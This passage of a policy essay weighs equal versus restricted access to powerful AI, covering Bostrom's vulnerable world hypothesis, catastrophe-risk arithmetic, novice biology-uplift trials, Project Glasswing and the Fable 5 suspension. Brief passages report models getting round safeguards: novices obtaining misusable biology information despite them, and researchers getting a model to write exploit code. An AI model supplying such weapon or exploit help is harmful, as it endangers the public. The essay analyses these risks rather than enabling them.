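Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop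 publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The police could have confiscated batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom thinks extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who were just curious would eventually have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if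 they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology can cause devastation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead make a biological agent that kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably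 have used them.

In the world where bombs are easy to make, giving everyone equal access to them protects no one. Equal access to AI could be much safer because people can also use it to design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but only if defences improve fast enough to make up for the larger number of people who can attack.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he writes that many people warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, germs and hacking, but he has yet to see a data series with such a trend. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely, extreme cases. His demand for data is fair for harms that are common enough to count, but less useful for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because the series would be all zeros until the first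 one.

### From a hundred capable people to a million

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance each year of making an attempt that will succeed unless somebody stops it. If *n* people have this ability and act independently, and nobody stops them, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk without defences | Share of attempts defenders must stop to keep the yearly risk at 1% |
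|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | None |
| 10,000 | 1% | None |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to about 63% over a century. To keep the risk for the whole century at 1%, defenders facing a million capable people would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

Nobody knows whether one in a million is the right figure, and the formula also depends on three simplifications. The first is that it treats people's attempts as independent, but people who rely on the same AI may all fail at the same step because it gives them the same bad advice. Suppose there is an even chance that such an obstacle stops everybody, and that without it each person is twice as likely to succeed as the formula assumes. The average number of catastrophes is still one a year for a million people, but the chance of at least one in a year falls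 from 63% to 43%. A better model might remove the obstacle for everyone on the same day. Attempts may also be linked by imitation, as Bostrom expects that a first attack would make the idea prominent, so more people would consider it.

The formula also assumes that newcomers are as likely to attack as the people who already have the ability. If they are ten times less likely, the yearly risk from a million of them falls from 63% to 9.5%. If they are ten times more likely, a catastrophe is almost certain within a year. People determined to commit mass murder have an unusually strong reason to acquire the skills, so perhaps most of them have already done so, and newcomers would be less dangerous on average. But years of training also exclude many people who act on impulse and give colleagues a chance to notice that something is wrong, and an AI that replaces the training would remove both protections.

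Finally, broad access might improve defences, but the improvement would have to be very large to offset the number of people who gain the ability to attack. Suppose 100 people have the ability today and defenders stop half of all attempts, making the yearly risk 0.005%. If broad access gives a million people the ability and also helps defenders stop 90% of attempts, the risk rises to 9.5%. Defenders would have to stop 99.995% of attempts to keep the risk at 0.005%. AI may well bring large improvements in defence, but a specialised laboratory can use a strong model whether or not the public has it. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory for this purpose, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

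### When well-meaning people misjudge a risk

A large number of actors can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person can take the same action alone, and each estimates imperfectly whether it would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens even if only one person thinks it is worthwhile. A larger group is therefore more likely to do something harmful by mistake.

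Suppose that publishing a certain model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory with such a model has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If there are ten laboratories and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 40%. With fifty laboratories, it is 92%. The chance would be lower if they shared their evidence, since they would then tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another and give weight to the group's judgment before acting alone.

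The unilateralist's curse does not apply to malicious people, because they aren't trying to do what is best for everyone. It also doesn't imply that large groups do too much in general. If an action is beneficial, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who sees this and does it. If any member can block an action, the group will instead block good actions too often.

In biology, the curse could affect people who wrongly believe their experiments are safe. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety rules. Most of them would mean no harm, so the risk of accidents would add to the risk from malicious people.

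### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

The number of people who could make a biological weapon depends on how much AI helps those who lack the skill. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher's article published by METR (2026). The researcher and Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether this ability would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

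*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of its kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

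Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The trial found no benefit on this main measure, but it could easily have missed one because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

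Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at the task of keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

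AI helped far more with biology that people could do at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that someone could misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

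The two results could both be right if the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. But bad advice was also an obstacle in the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks of participants who had used AI, focusing on a step that required no laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as successful, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them used a workable approach in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, went on to complete the task.

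They also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The benefit might therefore be larger in a new trial, but it isn't clear how much larger, because people who received good advice could still have failed in the lab.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weaker protection than many people assume. In their view, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Most dangerous projects would surely require more than a student's skills, but if AI can supply the expert judgment, the people it makes dangerous may be those who already have some training, a group that Hong and colleagues did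 not test.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. The safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, block requests for this kind of help, so Anthropic already relies on unequal access in biology.

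Machines may eventually do much of the practical work too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Turner notes that the published demonstrations, which involved no living cells or animals, don't show that a novice could use it to do dangerous work. Scientists have also used AI to help produce new viruses, but they were experts, so their success doesn't show what a beginner could do. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

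Specialists had expected AI to help more than it did in the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, which is a reason to be cautious about expert guesses of how much newer models would help.

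### The time it takes to respond

An attacker can prepare in secret for a year, while defenders usually can't start work on a vaccine for a new disease until somebody notices it. Defenders also have to make sure the vaccine is safe, because doctors will give it to healthy people, and an attacker has no such requirement.

This is why Dario Amodei expects biology to strongly favour attackers. In the July letter Anthropic published, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. Defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", he writes, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and by December several countries had authorised vaccines tested in large trials, but vaccinating billions of people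 took much longer.

In the epidemic described earlier, each case leads to two more every five days. Suppose doctors notice it on day 50, when there are about a thousand new cases. If a vaccine takes another 100 days, there will be about a billion new cases in the five days before it arrives. If AI helps people halve that delay, there will be about a million. AI can greatly speed up vaccine design, but trial volunteers still need time to develop immunity, and factories still have to make the doses.

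A real epidemic would slow down as people recovered or avoided one another. People can also slow it deliberately before anyone has a vaccine. If isolation and masks cut the spread from two new infections per case to 1.2 from day 50, there would be about 39,000 new cases in the five days up to day 150, instead of a billion. An existing drug might also work. These responses make Amodei's comparison less bleak than it first appears, but they depend much more on health services, stockpiles and public cooperation than on whether everyone has the same AI.

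His argument is also limited to weapons that spread. A poison doesn't pass from one victim to the next, so the number of victims doesn't keep doubling while doctors look for a treatment. One person with a poison could still commit a terrible crime, but would find it far harder to devastate civilisation.

### Zuckerberg's exception for biology

In an essay that Meta published, Mark Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons differently from cyberattacks. He doesn't claim that giving everyone the same knowledge of biology will make them safe. He proposes faster approval of cures and controls on materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge. He also wants AI laboratories to keep reducing these risks in their models. Over the long term, he relies on faster science.

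He also argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because it makes less money than cyberattacks. How reassuring this is depends on how many people had the ability. Suppose 10,000 people had it for 40 years, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There would be a 67% chance of no catastrophe in those 40 years. If AI then gave the ability to a million people, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% per year. But if a million people had already had the ability for 40 years, we would expect about 40 catastrophes at the same rate, so 40 years without one would be strong evidence that people with the ability almost never use it. So if Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are common and enough to be dangerous, the record is more reassuring than if the skills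 had been rare.

Zuckerberg's claim about materials conflicts with Amodei's worry that the materials for a weapon may be widely available. Hong and colleagues can't settle this, because they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so no one had to obtain materials or set up a lab. If materials are a serious obstacle, a person with excellent advice could still fail. If they are easy to get, limiting their distribution will achieve little unless the limits cover many ordinary supplies.

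Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". This would work if failed attempts gave a warning. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the first has a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But people may not notice a failure in a private laboratory, and a warning would come too late to withdraw any weights that people had already downloaded.

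In an article on Open Forum, David Wroe argues that if Zuckerberg's strategy needs an exception for the most dangerous use, it can't be very reliable for more immediate risks such as cyberattacks. That doesn't follow, because programmers can often repair a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months, so a strategy could work for software and fail for epidemics. It's sensible for Zuckerberg to limit his claim where its assumptions don't hold.

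But the exception weakens the general claim that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. Zuckerberg accepts, in effect, that when defence is slow and one success is enough, people need protection that a balance of power doesn't provide. Anyone who applies his argument to a new field therefore has to show that defenders there can respond in time, rather than assume it because everyone has the same AI.

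The exception is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same weights may help with both software and biology. Since people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot's attempt to do this for cyberattacks had a limited effect. Amodei mentions modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods worked for biology, Zuckerberg could keep his exception and still have open models.

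### Why the threat of punishment may not be enough

If people can't stop an attack, they might still deter it by threatening to punish the attacker. This works on attackers who expect to be identified and care about the consequences. Someone who releases a virus may not be identified, since investigators may need months to find out whether the outbreak was natural, and longer to find out who started it. Suppose an attack would gain someone 1 unit of value, and getting caught would lose them 20. They would still go ahead if they thought the chance of being caught was below about 5%.

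AI could strengthen this kind of deterrence by helping investigators trace an attack. But such deterrence doesn't work on someone who is willing to die or who wants everyone to die. Suppose one in twenty of the people who would otherwise attack is like this. With a million capable people, deterring all the others would still leave a yearly risk of about 5%. Giving billions of people equally powerful AI wouldn't deter such an attacker either, because they would have nothing to threaten the attacker with.

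Attackers who don't fear punishment may still need help from people who do. A supplier who could go to prison for selling to them has reason to ask questions, as does a friend who wants to live to call the police. If AI replaces accomplices and teachers, fewer people need to be involved, which weakens this protection and makes plots easier to keep secret.

States are different because they usually have leaders who want to survive and a population that a contagious weapon could also kill. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, so other countries have to deter it. Equal access to AI could strengthen deterrence if it let threatened countries identify the attacker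 and retaliate.

Equality alone doesn't make deterrence between states stable. Bostrom notes that many nuclear strategists think stability came only in the mid-1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines. He imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to track. If both countries had it, neither would have an advantage, but each would have a strong reason to strike first, because whichever waited might lose the ability to strike back.

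## What safety needs besides equal access

Equal access to AI won't be enough to keep people safe, just as equal numbers of missiles would not have been enough to make nuclear deterrence stable. The attacks and discoveries of 2026 point to five further checkable conditions.

| Condition | Outcome it guards against | What would show that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get a capability in time | Catastrophe | Attackers use it before the people who maintain exposed systems can |
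| Defenders can deploy what they learn | Catastrophe | Known flaws pile up faster than people install repairs |
| Investigators can detect attacks and trace them | Catastrophe and a concealed edge | Victims overlook staged attacks, or investigators blame the wrong people |
| Physical bottlenecks hold | Catastrophe and domination | Suppliers fill test orders they should refuse, or one actor gathers most of the computing power |
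| Someone independent knows about stronger private models | A concealed edge and domination | Only the developer, or a government that wants to use the model, knows what it can do |

PHP's developers got the capability in time, since researchers had working exploits about two months before Amazon saw anyone try to use the flaws. But the owners of PHP servers couldn't install a patch until four days after that attempt. Hugging Face's defenders also lacked the capability they needed, because an account with a leading provider doesn't help if the model won't read the attack log.

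The main measure of deployment is how many machines are still exposed or, in an epidemic, how many people have been vaccinated.

An organisation can be good at detecting attacks but bad at tracing them. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the responders didn't know who was behind the attack until OpenAI disclosed that it came from its own evaluation. A company can test its detection by hiring a team to break in without warning and timing how long it takes somebody to notice. A government could route staged attacks through several countries and see how often its investigators name the right team. If they usually fail, threats of punishment won't deter many people.

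Inspectors can test suppliers of dangerous materials in a similar way, by placing orders that the suppliers should refuse and counting how many they fill. Computing power is the most important bottleneck for domination, and it is easier to count.

METR's work at Anthropic was a step towards independent disclosure, but Anthropic chose to give METR access and could keep most of the important evidence out of the published report. A stricter test would require that an outsider can see everything and publish without the developer's consent.

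None of these conditions requires everyone to have the same model. Broad access can help with timing and detection, but it does little for the other three. All five also depend on the AIs doing what their users intend.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should concentrate on using the time before dangerous capabilities spread. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

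*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. In her response, Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks terrorists can't be denied access permanently, because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid may need a huge data centre at first but might run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

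She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch the few large uranium stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can improve their forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that defenders start earlier. Much of the work to do in that time doesn't involve AI. Her examples include plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

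She doesn't promise that this will be enough. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Her argument also doesn't cover domination by whoever has the most advanced AI, since the falling cost of last year's abilities doesn't let anyone catch up with the leader.

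How much a head start helps depends on how fast people patch their systems. Suppose people patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. A six-month head start allows three halvings, which leave 12.5% of the systems exposed when attackers get the capability. In general, a head start of *t* months with a halving time of *h* months leaves (1/2)^(*t*/*h*) of the systems exposed. Patching twice as fast therefore has the same effect as doubling the head start, and either would leave about 1.6% exposed. At the original speed, reaching 1% would require a head start of a little over 13 months.

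Patching can't start until someone has written a patch. If defenders spend four of the six months finding, confirming and repairing a flaw, the number of exposed systems has time to halve only once, so half are still exposed at the end.

People also patch at very different speeds. Suppose the unpatched share halves every month for 80% of systems, but only every twelve months for the other 20%, in places like hospitals and small firms. After six months, about 15% of all systems are still exposed, nearly all of them in the slow group. After another six months, 10% are still exposed. Past a certain point, helping the slow group patch faster reduces exposure much more than keeping the model from attackers for longer.

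Defenders may not get much more than six months anyway. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months on most measures of general or hacking ability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that according to most assessments, China is likely to have comparable hacking models within a year, if it doesn't have them already.

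### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the largest public attempt so far to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

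By 22 May, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. One flaw, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website.

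Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought it was missing some of the patches. But some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Businesses could repair their own code more easily. In three weeks, customers of a scanning product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could use but that was weaker than the one used on the open-source projects, patched more than 2,100 flaws.

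On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to Capital Brief, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for individual security professionals and created three tiers of access.

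Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked fixes using Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 9 November. It had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 (0.6% of the total) as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

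The 0.6% figure makes the project look worse than it was. The total includes duplicates and unchecked findings, while the count of 217 leaves out most of what partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs. The ledger is also incomplete. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 fixes in September, when Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421.

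Even so, open-source repairs are slow, and Anthropic's early figures overstated how serious the flaws were. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Outsiders can't work out what share of the partners' 10,000 flaws is still open, because neither Anthropic nor the partners have published it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

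The head start ended within about seven months, at least on one measure. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that it matched Mythos 5, the successor to Glasswing's first model, in simulated attacks. In June, Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to twelve months to match Mythos Preview. If the share of exposed systems halved every two months, 9% would still be exposed after seven months. Large partners such as Mozilla may have reached that level, but the open-source projects in the ledger almost certainly didn't.

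VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using only two of them. This is encouraging because defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, though attackers may also have had easier ways to break in.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. It was available for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the export order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the national security concern. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

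The Amazon researchers whose report prompted the order had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary work for a defender. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could check it.

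Security professionals objected within days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to the government, with signatories from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

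The legal scholar Peter Swire pointed out in Scientific American that the government had used export controls to block Americans, too, from using a product. He compared this to the 1990s, when the US classed encryption software as a munition and tightly restricted its export, until the Clinton administration relaxed many of the controls.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more of the harmless requests from people fixing ordinary bugs, so the public got back a slightly less useful tool for defence.

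The suspension probably did little direct damage to security. With a six-month head start and the share of exposed systems halving every two months, stopping all patching for the full 18 days would have raised the share still exposed at the end from 12.5% to 15.3%. But people kept patching, using other models or no model at all. The lasting harm was to trust in hosted models. The Chinese company behind GLM-5.2 released it on 13 June and cited the ban as evidence that American models were unreliable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. A hospital that builds its defences around a hosted model now has to plan for losing access suddenly, including outside office hours.

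### Giving defenders more than a model

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Shaun Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure the disease. In a 2025 report, they introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Depending on how dangerous an ability is, developers would promote access to it, manage access, or deny access by default. Defenders have priority at all three levels, including denial by default.

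Their 2026 article is mostly about promoting access, which they think both Anthropic and OpenAI have neglected. They want governments to decide which defenders most need help, turn models into tools that fit those defenders' work, and send engineers to install them. A water utility can't just install a new model, because a mistake might shut off the water. An attacker needs much less preparation and, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Its engineers can test these tools on a digital copy of a hospital's systems.

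This would address the deployment problem that Glasswing ran into, but the scale is daunting. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt conclude in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that company programmes are too limited and that the US government should run its own.

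Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, would rather change which technologies people build, speeding up those that make defence easier relative to attack. He set out this idea in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Better ventilation in a school, for example, removes some of a virus from the air no matter who released it or which AI they used. A proof that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw also holds no matter who attacks the program or which AI they use.

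In "Balance of power", an essay from December 2025, Buterin argues that companies can spread a product widely while keeping control of it. To avoid concentrating power, he wants to spread the control as well. But a world with many powerful actors has more people who could do great harm, so he wants defensive technology to make that world safer. This is a better argument than one for equal access alone, because Buterin accepts that spreading power isn't safe by itself. It doesn't settle what to do if a dangerous model arrives years before the defences against it.

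### Four access rules

A developer with a new and dangerous model could publish the weights immediately. It could instead release the model in stages, first to selected defenders, then to the public with safeguards, and perhaps later as open weights. It could give access only to selected defenders and set no date for wider release. Or it could keep the model permanently within the company and a few government bodies.

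| Condition | Immediate open release | Staged release | Restricted access for defenders | Lasting restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in time | Same day as attackers | Early for some, later for the rest | Early for those admitted | Only for a few |
| Deployment | No time to prepare | Time to prepare | Time to prepare, but many depend on others' repairs | Time to prepare, with little help for most |
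| Detection and tracing | No central record of use, but responders can run the model freely | Records until the weights are public | Records of all authorised use | Records that few outsiders can see |
| Physical bottlenecks | Must hold at once | Time to strengthen them | Time to strengthen them | Less pressure on them until a rival catches up |
| Independent disclosure | Covers this model, but not the next | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule, and matters most |

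For software flaws, staged release looks best, because defenders can use the early months to make lasting repairs. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, but without publishing the weights at the end. The stages can't last much longer than it takes rivals to catch up. Once attackers can download an equally good model, withholding this one only hurts defenders, so immediate release becomes the better choice. Immediate release is also the strongest option where people fear the developer or their own government more than they fear criminals.

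Lasting restriction is easiest to justify for help with pandemic weapons, because good defences may not be ready for years. Toner's argument about falling costs applies here too, so the restriction has to last long enough to put in place vaccines, stockpiles and controls on materials that will still work after it fails. A developer can restrict only biology in a hosted model, but this is much harder with published weights.

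None of the four rules ensures that repairs are installed. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that tiering access to the best tools is not the most effective strategy, because defenders still have to find and patch the flaws. The institute is right that access is the smaller part of the problem, but giving defenders a head start affects how many flaws are still open when attackers arrive.

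### Who chooses the trusted defenders

Whoever chooses the trusted defenders may gain the advantage that restricted access is supposed to prevent. A company could admit its customers and leave out its competitors. A government could admit its own intelligence agency, which might find flaws in other countries' software and keep them secret. Exclusive access would also make it easier for a head of state to carry out a coup.

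Some of this favouritism was already visible in 2026. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) from both parties wrote to the White House about Mythos, citing reports that the White House had opposed a plan to widen access and that the agency that protects America's civilian infrastructure had no access. In June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations while foreign partners waited. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and the EU had said Anthropic was offering it access, but the rest of the world was left out. Restriction also suits a company that sells access. The Next Web calls Anthropic's position on open weights coherent but "extremely convenient".

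Supporters of broad access also have to deal with unequal access. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) would give an advantage to an institution that has police and an army. Even a developer that publishes every model has each one first and chooses when to release it. Somebody always has a head start, so safety also depends on what limits their use of it.

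Independent oversight is one answer. The House members asked for clear criteria for access, vetting of recipients, and a way to revoke access quickly after misuse. These measures would make favouritism easier to see, but the overseer must be able to overrule the people who benefit from it. A White House office could restrain Anthropic but would be a poor check on the White House itself. Courts, a legislature's own technical staff or inspectors from several countries would do better, provided they could see everyone who has access and what those users do with it.

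Time limits on restricted access can keep an advantage from becoming permanent. If every restricted model had to reach a wider group after six months, unless an independent body agreed to an extension, a developer couldn't withhold it merely by calling it dangerous. But the limit wouldn't stop someone who needs only a few weeks. An intelligence agency could break into a thousand networks in that time and still be inside them after the wider group got the model.

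Wide eligibility makes it harder to favour friends. Anyone who maintains software that a million people rely on could qualify, whatever their country or politics, and opposition parties and journalists could qualify for help protecting themselves. But every new member is another possible source of leaks. According to the House letter, unauthorised users had reportedly reached Mythos through an outside contractor's systems within two weeks of Glasswing's launch. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak over six months would be 26% with 50 organisations and 70% with 200. With the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need access, a leak would be practically certain.

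A service that returns only results, like the code scans by Mythos 5, avoids part of this trade-off, because customers can't direct the model at anyone else. Such a service could be open to far more organisations than Glasswing was. Anthropic would still decide who could use it, and a government could still order the company to switch it off.
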